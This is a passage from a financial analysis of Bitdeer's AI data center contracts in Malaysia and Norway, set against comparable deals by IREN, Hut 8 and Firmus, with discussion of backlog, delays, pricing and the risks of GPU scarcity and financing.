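That makes the lease's credit support important, and TheEnergyMag reported in August that it was still subject to conditions. The building still needs $500 million, or roughly $4 million per IT megawatt. GPU equipment would cost about $29 million per IT megawatt at IREN's price.

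The two A102 announcements followed later in August. In mid-September, Bitdeer secured another 65.1 megawatts on its existing campus in Malaysia, according to The Datatech Times' *Bitdeer AI adds 65MW Johor facility as AI cloud pipeline tops $7bn* (2026). That is nearly seven times A102's capacity and exactly three times A201's, so Bitdeer may be planning three more buildings of A201's design. If so, they would together hold 384 GB300 racks.

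On 29 September Bitdeer announced that customers had committed to more than 70% of A201. The company expects them to pay more than $1.7 billion over five years if the site enters service as planned, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer’s September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026). The unsold part, up to 6.5 megawatts, could bring in about $700 million more at the same price.

Bitdeer has leased the A201 building for ten years, twice as long as the customers' commitments. At the rents assumed in the A102 budget, it would owe $130 million to $260 million for the final five years of the lease, whether or not it found new customers.

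On 19 August, Bitdeer reported a pipeline of about 24.5 megawatts. Within six weeks, it had signed contracts for about 20 megawatts, covering the second half of A102 and most of A201 and worth about $2.1 billion in total. These contracts are good evidence that Bitdeer can sell capacity.

Bitdeer still needs many more customers to fill 350 megawatts. In September, The Datatech Times put the value of its prospective contracts at over $7 billion. At the prices Bitdeer got for A102 and A201, those contracts would fill only about 60 to 85 megawatts. Even if every prospect signed, Bitdeer would have less than a third of its target under contract.

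### Does Tydal count toward the 350 megawatts?

The 121 megawatts leased to Volta probably do not count toward the target, which is for AI cloud capacity. Bitdeer's July site list labels that part of Tydal as colocation. A summary of the third-quarter results published by 24/7 Wall St. also lists Tydal separately from the 332 megawatts of secured AI cloud space.

The mid-September total supports this reading. The Datatech Times reported 206.5 megawatts of secured AI cloud capacity, including the new Malaysian site. Tydal's 121 megawatts, A102, A201 and the new site would add up to 217.3 megawatts, which already exceeds that total. Without Tydal, the new site and the sites that Bitdeer's July list marked only for AI cloud add up to about 197 megawatts. That is close to the reported total, although the list mixes total power with IT power.

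The later figure is harder to explain. Secured capacity rose by about 125 megawatts between mid-September and the third-quarter results, slightly more than the size of the Tydal lease. Bitdeer may have started counting Tydal, or it may have added space elsewhere. It was considering AI conversions at two large mines, in Molde, Norway, and Rockdale, Texas.

If the 332 megawatts include the Tydal lease, Bitdeer has secured only about 211 megawatts for its own AI cloud, or 60% of the target. Another 47 megawatts at Tydal, due in the second half of 2027, could count toward the target in any case, because Bitdeer has said it might use them for colocation or AI cloud.

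Some of Bitdeer's other large sites will not be ready in time to count toward the target. The company expects to energize its 300-megawatt site in Ohio, formerly called Niles and now Weathersfield, in the fourth quarter of 2028, a little earlier than originally planned but still after the deadline.

### Why is the backlog so much larger than the run rate?

At the end of September, Bitdeer had an AI cloud backlog of about $2.9 billion and an annualized run rate of about $86 million. The backlog is 34 times the run rate, mainly because it includes up to five years of revenue from data centers that have not opened. The run rate cannot include A102, which alone should bring in about $160 million a year.

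Most of the backlog comes from two sites:

| Part of the backlog | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| A102 | $0.8 billion |
| Other commitments already in the August backlog | $0.1 billion |
| A201 | $1.7 billion |
| Not explained | $0.3 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.9 billion** |

Bitdeer described the A102 and A201 amounts as "over" $800 million and $1.7 billion, so rounding could account for up to about $200 million of the unexplained amount. The rest probably comes from contracts that Bitdeer has not announced separately. The Tydal lease cannot be part of the $2.9 billion backlog because it is worth more than that.

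The $0.1 billion of other commitments in August was only a little more than a year of revenue at the current run rate. Existing customers' contracts therefore seem fairly short, and Bitdeer may have to renew or replace many of them while it opens the new sites.

If A102 and A201 open as planned and existing customers stay, the run rate should reach about $590 million by the middle of 2027. The AI cloud's revenue for the full year would be lower, at about $460 million, assuming both new sites are in service from 1 April.

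#### A higher price at A201

If customers have taken exactly 70% of the A201 site, their commitments there are worth about $22 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $17 million at A102. Customers may have taken somewhat more than 70%, but the prices would match only if they had taken about 93%.

Prices may have risen in September, or the A201 contracts may include more services. It is also possible that A102's 9.5 megawatts include cooling and other overhead, while A201's 21.7 megawatts are for computers alone. If overhead adds 30% to the computers' demand at A102, A102's price also comes to about $22 million per IT megawatt. The matching prices make this explanation more plausible, but they could be a coincidence. With that much overhead, the whole building would hold about 42 GB300 racks instead of 56.

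### How did Bitdeer's earlier forecasts turn out?

In October 2025 Bitdeer published several forecasts for its AI business. It has installed GPUs about as quickly as it said it would, but it has been much slower to build large AI data centers.

| Forecast in October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,160 GPUs in the cloud by the end of 2025 | Probably installed on time, but about half were still in testing |
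| More than 200 IT megawatts of AI computing in operation by the end of 2026 | An estimated 6 to 10 megawatts in September 2026, with about 60 more due at Tydal by year-end |
| In the "most optimistic scenario", a run rate above $2 billion at the end of 2026 | $86 million in September 2026 |
| Tydal converted by the fourth quarter of 2026, with 164 IT megawatts | Completion due in stages from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the second half of 2027 |
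| Clarington, Ohio, completed in the second quarter of 2027 | No current date |

The $2 billion was a best case rather than a promise, and it assumed that Bitdeer would fill all 200 megawatts with its own GPUs. The run rate in September 2026 was about 4% of the $2 billion.

Bitdeer fell short of $2 billion because it had so little capacity running, not because prices were too low. The best case implied a price of $10 million per megawatt a year, and A102's customers have agreed to pay about $17 million. At that price, Bitdeer would have needed only about 120 megawatts to reach $2 billion.

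The 200-megawatt forecast is a fairer test because it is what Bitdeer said it expected to happen. Even if the first half of the Tydal lease is ready by the end of December, Bitdeer will have only about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the forecast. The tenant's computers at Tydal may also start running later than that.

#### Growth in GPUs

Bitdeer's GPU fleet grew more than sevenfold, from 584 in September 2025 to 4,328 a year later. Its run rate grew nearly elevenfold, from $8 million to $86 million. Revenue per GPU rose partly because Bitdeer added newer chips, and partly because 83 of the original GPUs had no subscriber in September 2025.

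Most of this growth came early. The run rate rose from $8 million in Bitdeer's October 2025 update to more than $69 million by the following spring, then reached $86 million in August. Neither the number of GPUs nor the run rate changed in September, although EconoTimes reported that the share of GPUs in use rose from 92% to 95%. Bitdeer may have used the newly active GPUs itself.

A102 should nearly double the fleet, and A201 is designed for about 9,200 more GPUs.

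#### Delays at the larger sites

Clarington was Bitdeer's top priority for AI in October 2025. The local utility had confirmed that all 570 megawatts would be available by the end of September 2026. In January, Bitdeer AI wrote that the group was "constructing" a data center there. But by August, Bitdeer described only design and preparation work, and it had withdrawn the completion date. It said a neighboring company's legal action could delay the power and the construction.

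Bitdeer has also changed its Tennessee project, which in January was a 37-megawatt conversion of the mine at Knoxville. It has since redesigned the project for customers who want larger deployments, and now lists the site at 86 megawatts, with completion due in the third quarter of 2027. The redesign could give Bitdeer a more useful data center, but completion would come only about six months before the deadline for the 350-megawatt target.

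Tydal is closer to the original plan. If overhead takes the same share of the last 47 megawatts as it does of the leased part, the site will provide about 164 IT megawatts, the amount Bitdeer forecast. The final stage will be about a year late.

Bitdeer has done better in mining. In October 2025, it forecast that its own machines would reach 40 exahashes (40 quintillion mining calculations) per second by the end of the month. They reached 41.2, according to results Bitdeer (2025) published in November.

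The delays are a reason for caution about the 350-megawatt target, which depends partly on converting mines. They are less relevant to A102, which is not a converted mine.

### Is A102 on schedule?

In its 31 August release, Bitdeer expected both power and service at A102 in the first quarter of 2027, which is the most recent date for the site. EconoTimes's reports on the October update and the November results neither give a new date nor mention a delay, but the November report came out before the new US export rule took effect.

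Before service can start, the building needs power and working cooling, and Bitdeer needs the racks in Malaysia, with a US license for any that require one. The racks then have to be installed and tested.

Bitdeer said in October that it had procured more than 100 GPU racks at market prices. At an estimated 170 kilowatts per rack, A102 needs about 56 racks, and the signed part of A201 needs about 90. If all the procured racks are for these two sites, they would cover A102 and roughly half of the signed part of A201.

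"Procured" may only mean ordered. A hundred GB300 racks would contain 7,200 GPUs, but Bitdeer's count of deployed GPUs did not change between August and September, so most of the racks were not yet in place. At the prices in the A102 budget, the hundred racks would cost at least $400 million. That is nearly twice the cash Bitdeer held at the end of September, so it must be relying on prepayments, loans or later payment dates.

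The closest precedent is Bitdeer's first group of GB200 racks in Malaysia. The 2-megawatt Cyberjaya site, where the racks probably are, opened in November 2025. Bitdeer (2026) reported that eight GB200 units were installed but still being tested at the end of December. The company launched the service on 14 January, which suggests about two months from opening to service. A102 has about seven times as many racks, but the team now has more experience and can work on several racks at once.

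Bitdeer also plans to install A201's equipment between January and April 2027, so its engineers will probably work on both sites at once. Together the sites have room for about 184 racks. Bitdeer had announced only ten racks of this type in service by the end of May, including two GB300s. If racks or engineers are scarce, it may have to choose which customers to serve first.

The first public sign of progress may be Bitdeer's monthly GPU count, which should rise by about 3,000 to 4,000 when the A102 racks are in place. The count could rise before the site earns anything, because Bitdeer described the GB200 racks as "deployed" while it was still testing them. A rise of about $160 million in the run rate would be better evidence that both halves of A102 had entered service.

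## How does the contract compare with other AI computing deals?

The first A102 customer is paying an unusually high price for a very small amount of capacity. The contract works out to about $16.8 million per megawatt per year, compared with $9.7 million in IREN's contract with Microsoft and about $2 million in leases for data center space alone. The cost of the GPUs explains most of the gap between A102 and the leases. The gap with IREN is harder to explain, but it may reflect a growing scarcity of GPUs in 2026.

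### The contracts side by side

The table shows only the first A102 contract, which is assumed to cover exactly half of the site. In the A201 row, customers are assumed to have taken exactly 70% of that building.

| Provider and site | Customer | What it rents | Length | Megawatts | Total value | Value per megawatt per year | Prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdeer, A102, Malaysia | Unnamed | GPUs | 5 years | 4.75 | $400 million | $16.8 million | Undisclosed; Bitdeer generally seeks over 50% of capital expenditure |
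| Bitdeer, A201, Malaysia | Customers for over 70% of the site | GPUs | 5 years | About 15 | Over $1.7 billion | About $22 million | Same general aim |
| IREN, Childress, Texas | Microsoft | GPUs | 5 years on average | 200 | $9.7 billion | $9.7 million | 20% of contract value |
| Bitdeer, Tydal, Norway | A Volta subsidiary | Space, power and cooling | 16 years | 121 | $4.7 billion | $2.4 million | Tenant buys the GPUs |
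| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | Fluidstack | Space, power and cooling | 15 years | 245 | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million | Tenant buys the GPUs |

Like Bitdeer, IREN and Hut 8 are bitcoin miners that have moved into AI. Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, signed the River Bend lease in December 2025 to supply computing to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Google guaranteed the rent for the full 15 years.

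In September 2026 OpenAI agreed to rent computing in Malaysia from Firmus, an Australian company, for several years. This deal would be a useful comparison, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI орендує потужності двох нових дата-центрів у Малайзії для обчислень ШІ* (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity*, reports that OpenAI will have dedicated capacity at two sites and will be an anchor customer, a large early tenant whose commitment helps a project go ahead. The deal brought Firmus's total contracted capacity, across all its customers, to more than 900 megawatts.

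### Renting GPUs and renting space

A102's price is seven times Tydal's, but Bitdeer will not earn seven times as much profit per megawatt. In the high-cost budget for A102, about $7.4 million of the $16.8 million per megawatt goes to equipment each year, $4.0 million to rent and electricity, and $2.8 million to staff, other running costs and interest. That leaves a profit of $2.7 million per megawatt, compared with $8.7 million in the low-cost budget.

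At Tydal, Bitdeer does not have to buy GPUs, and the tenant pays for the electricity. Bitdeer does have to pay for the building, maintenance and interest, so its profit will be less than the $2.4 million per megawatt it receives in rent each year. If costs at A102 are high, the two sites could still earn similar profits per megawatt.

The profits also last for different lengths of time. In about 2032, Bitdeer will have to find new customers for A102's GPUs, which will be several generations old by then, while the Tydal lease will still have more than a decade to run.

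Rent at Tydal probably rises over time as well. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Bitdeer, says the lease includes a single eight-year extension that would bring its total value to $8 billion. The extra years would pay about $410 million each, 40% more than the average for the first 16. Rent that started at about $1.9 million per megawatt a year and rose by about 3% every year would produce both totals. An old GPU, by contrast, usually rents for less each year because customers can get more computing from a newer one.

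### Why A102 costs more than IREN's contract

IREN's contract with Microsoft is the closest match because it covers the same Nvidia system for the same length of time. Microsoft's purchasing power and the A102 customer's hurry could each explain part of the price difference. The difference is more surprising because the GB300 was Nvidia's current system when Microsoft signed in November 2025, but by August 2026 its successor was due on the market.

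Bitdeer should collect more revenue than IREN for each dollar it spends on equipment. IREN (2025) agreed to pay about $5.8 billion for GPUs and related equipment, or 60% of what Microsoft will pay it over their contract. Bitdeer's estimated equipment cost for the first A102 contract is 28% to 44% of the revenue.

Bitdeer may need that larger margin. At IREN's price per megawatt, the first A102 contract would bring in about $230 million instead of $400 million. Bitdeer would then make about $37 million under the low-cost budget and lose about $106 million under the high-cost one.

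IREN can probably charge less than Bitdeer and still make money. It is installing the GPUs in its own new buildings on a 750-megawatt campus in Texas and buying equipment for 200 megawatts at once. Bitdeer is buying equipment for 9.5 megawatts at A102 and probably pays rent.

### Why A201 appears to cost more than A102

In both of its A102 announcements, Bitdeer said that contract value per megawatt varies with the mix of services, the length of the contract and the site. The commitments at A102 and A201 both last five years, so the remaining explanations for the difference between them are the services, the sites and any rise in market prices between August and September.

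EconoTimes gave no reason for the higher price in its report on the A201 commitments. The difference may disappear if A102's 9.5 megawatts include cooling and other overhead. Bitdeer plans 128 racks for A201, so customers taking 70% of that capacity would get about 6,450 GPUs and pay about $6.00 per GPU-hour. That is almost the same as the $6.04 estimated for A102 with a 30% overhead.

### Prepayments on the same basis

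Bitdeer aims to have customers prepay more than 50% of capital expenditure. Microsoft agreed to prepay IREN 20% of the whole contract's value, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Adding It Up* that Microsoft's prepayment equals 33.3% of IREN's bill for the chips. Bitdeer's target for A102 is higher, at half the equipment cost, but the two prepayments are about the same as a share of revenue. Bitdeer's would be 14% to 22% of the contract's value, or roughly 8 to 13 months of fees. Microsoft is paying IREN about $1.94 billion in advance, equal to a full year of fees.

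IREN has since announced a five-year contract with a much larger prepayment. In early November 2026 it said the customer would prepay 90% of "associated GPU capex". Cape Fear Advisors points out that this figure comes from a press release, while the Microsoft terms are in a regulatory filing. Bitdeer's 50% also comes from a press release and is only a general aim.

Microsoft pays 20% of the value of each stage of the project before IREN delivers it, according to a filing by IREN. IREN credits that money against fees due after the 24th month of service, so Microsoft pays full fees for the first two years, when IREN most needs cash to repay the money it borrowed for the equipment.

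On the same terms, the first A102 customer would pay $80 million before service began, then the full $20 million a quarter for two years. If the $80 million were credited evenly over the remaining three years, the customer would pay about $13.3 million a quarter during that period. Bitdeer would have received $240 million, or 60% of the contract's value, by the end of the second year.

These terms would also protect Bitdeer better if the customer defaulted and the contract let Bitdeer keep the prepayment. After 30 months, about $67 million of it would still be uncredited, compared with $40 million if the contract had credited it evenly from the start.

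### What is unusual about A102

A102 stands out most for its small size. Microsoft is renting about 42 times as much capacity from IREN as the first A102 customer is from Bitdeer, and Fluidstack is renting about 52 times as much from Hut 8. A small contract is easier to finance, and if the customer left, Bitdeer would need to replace only a few megawatts of demand. But a small order gives Bitdeer little bargaining power with Nvidia's suppliers, and some costs, such as keeping engineers on call at all hours, do not shrink in proportion to the number of GPUs.

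The unnamed customer makes A102 much harder to judge. An investor in IREN can look up Microsoft's accounts and credit rating, which is the highest available. Fluidstack is a young private company, but Google's guarantee means Hut 8 should still get its rent if Fluidstack cannot pay. At Tydal, Bitdeer has named the tenant's parent but not the AI lab that will use the computers. For the first A102 contract, the only public evidence of the customer's credit is Bitdeer's own description.

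The five-year term is short compared with the leases but normal for GPUs, which lose much of their value in that time. A building and its power connection can serve several generations of chips, so a tenant can sensibly commit to them for 15 years.

A102's GPUs will also compete with newer chips nearby. Firmus plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after GB300, to supply OpenAI. If Bitdeer had to replace an A102 customer in 2029, potential customers could probably choose newer equipment elsewhere in Malaysia instead.

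### Evidence that computing is scarce

Bitdeer sold all of A102 and most of A201 before either building had power. At the end of September, its existing GPUs were 95% in use, including its own use. This is good evidence that computing was scarce in 2026, at least for customers who wanted it within a few months.

The prices also suggest that computing capacity is scarce. IREN signed at $9.7 million per megawatt per year in November 2025, and Bitdeer signed at about $17 million in August 2026 and perhaps $22 million in September. Three contracts of very different sizes cannot establish a market trend, but an abundant product would not normally become more expensive just as its successor arrived.

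Demand has also kept growing at much larger companies. CoreWeave's revenue rose to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.37 billion a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026).

The shortage may not last until 2032. In October 2025, Bitdeer expected demand to exceed supply only "through 2027", according to a summary of its plans on TipRanks. A102 is due to open in early 2027, so about four of the contract's five years fall outside that forecast. Bitdeer may now expect a longer shortage, but even its old forecast gave it good reason to seek a five-year commitment while customers were competing for GPUs.

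The customer could have signed for five years even if it expected GPU rents to fall sharply, especially if it could not find 2,000 GPUs to rent short-term. Suppose it expected rents to fall to half the contract's rate after two years. Renting short-term would then cost $120 million for the last three years, so the $400 million contract would be cheaper overall if short-term rent in the first two years were more than $140 million a year, or about $7.90 per GPU-hour. CoreWeave's public price for a slightly weaker GPU was $10.50 per GPU-hour in 2025.

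Providers also need early contracts to borrow, so companies with little cash would try to sign before opening even in a weaker market. The speed and price of the sales are better evidence of scarcity than whether they were made before power was available.

### Borrowed money and a few large buyers

The more pessimistic explanation is that a few companies are placing most of the large orders, and that they and their suppliers depend on investors and lenders to fund those orders. Microsoft became IREN's largest customer when it signed in 2025. It had made several other multibillion-dollar deals in the previous year, including one with CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025). OpenAI is the anchor customer at two Firmus sites, and Anthropic's demand supports the Hut 8 lease. If one of these companies cut its plans, several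 providers could lose expected business at once.

Large buyers do change their plans. OpenAI's Stargate data center project in South Korea had run into obstacles and was on hold in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), which cited Datacenter Dynamics. This is weak evidence of falling demand, because OpenAI was adding capacity in Malaysia at the same time. But it shows that a large announced data center project with a well-known customer can still be delayed.

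Some of the financing is also circular, because a supplier has invested in a company that buys from it. Nvidia took part in Firmus's latest funding round, InternetUA reported, and Firmus plans to install Nvidia's chips on a large scale. Such an investment can make sense for both companies, but some of the chipmaker's sales then depend on money it supplied. If customers stopped renting from Firmus, Nvidia could lose future sales and the value of its investment.

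An AI developer may also prepay a cloud company with money raised from investors. The cloud company spends the prepayment on GPUs and borrows the rest of the cost against the developer's promise to keep paying. If investors then stop funding the developer, the cloud company may lose its revenue and its lender may not be repaid. It is not known whether the first A102 customer would pay from its own profits or from money it has raised.

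A 90% prepayment like IREN's can support either view of the market. The customer may be so short of computing that it is willing to pay for most of its supplier's chips, or the supplier may be asking for the money upfront because borrowing and issuing shares have become too expensive.

Raising money from shareholders became harder in the fall of 2026. Between 30 September and 6 November, shares in IREN, CoreWeave and Nebius, another AI cloud company, fell by 45% to 47%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The Nasdaq Composite fell 8.5%. After a 47% fall, a company has to sell nearly twice as many new shares to raise the same amount.

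Companies that mainly rent out space did not clearly do better than AI cloud companies. Shares in Core Scientific and TeraWulf, two bitcoin miners that lease data centers to AI companies, fell by 26% and 23%. But shares in Cipher, which also has large leases of this kind, fell by 59%, more than those of any of the AI cloud companies. Investors may have judged each company's debts and progress as much as its business model.

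They were also watching delays closely. The bank Cantor Fitzgerald cut its target price for IREN's shares from $99 to $47 after the company's November results. It still recommended the shares, and wrote that the results had beaten expectations financially but "missed on timing expectations".

A general fall in AI spending could hurt A102 even if its customers kept paying. Bitdeer would probably have to pay more for any loan it had not yet arranged, and lenders might insist on larger prepayments. If a customer defaulted, Bitdeer would have to look for a replacement while other providers were also trying to fill empty capacity. At IREN's 2025 price, a replacement would pay about $46 million a year for the first customer's share of A102, compared with the $80 million Bitdeer now expects.
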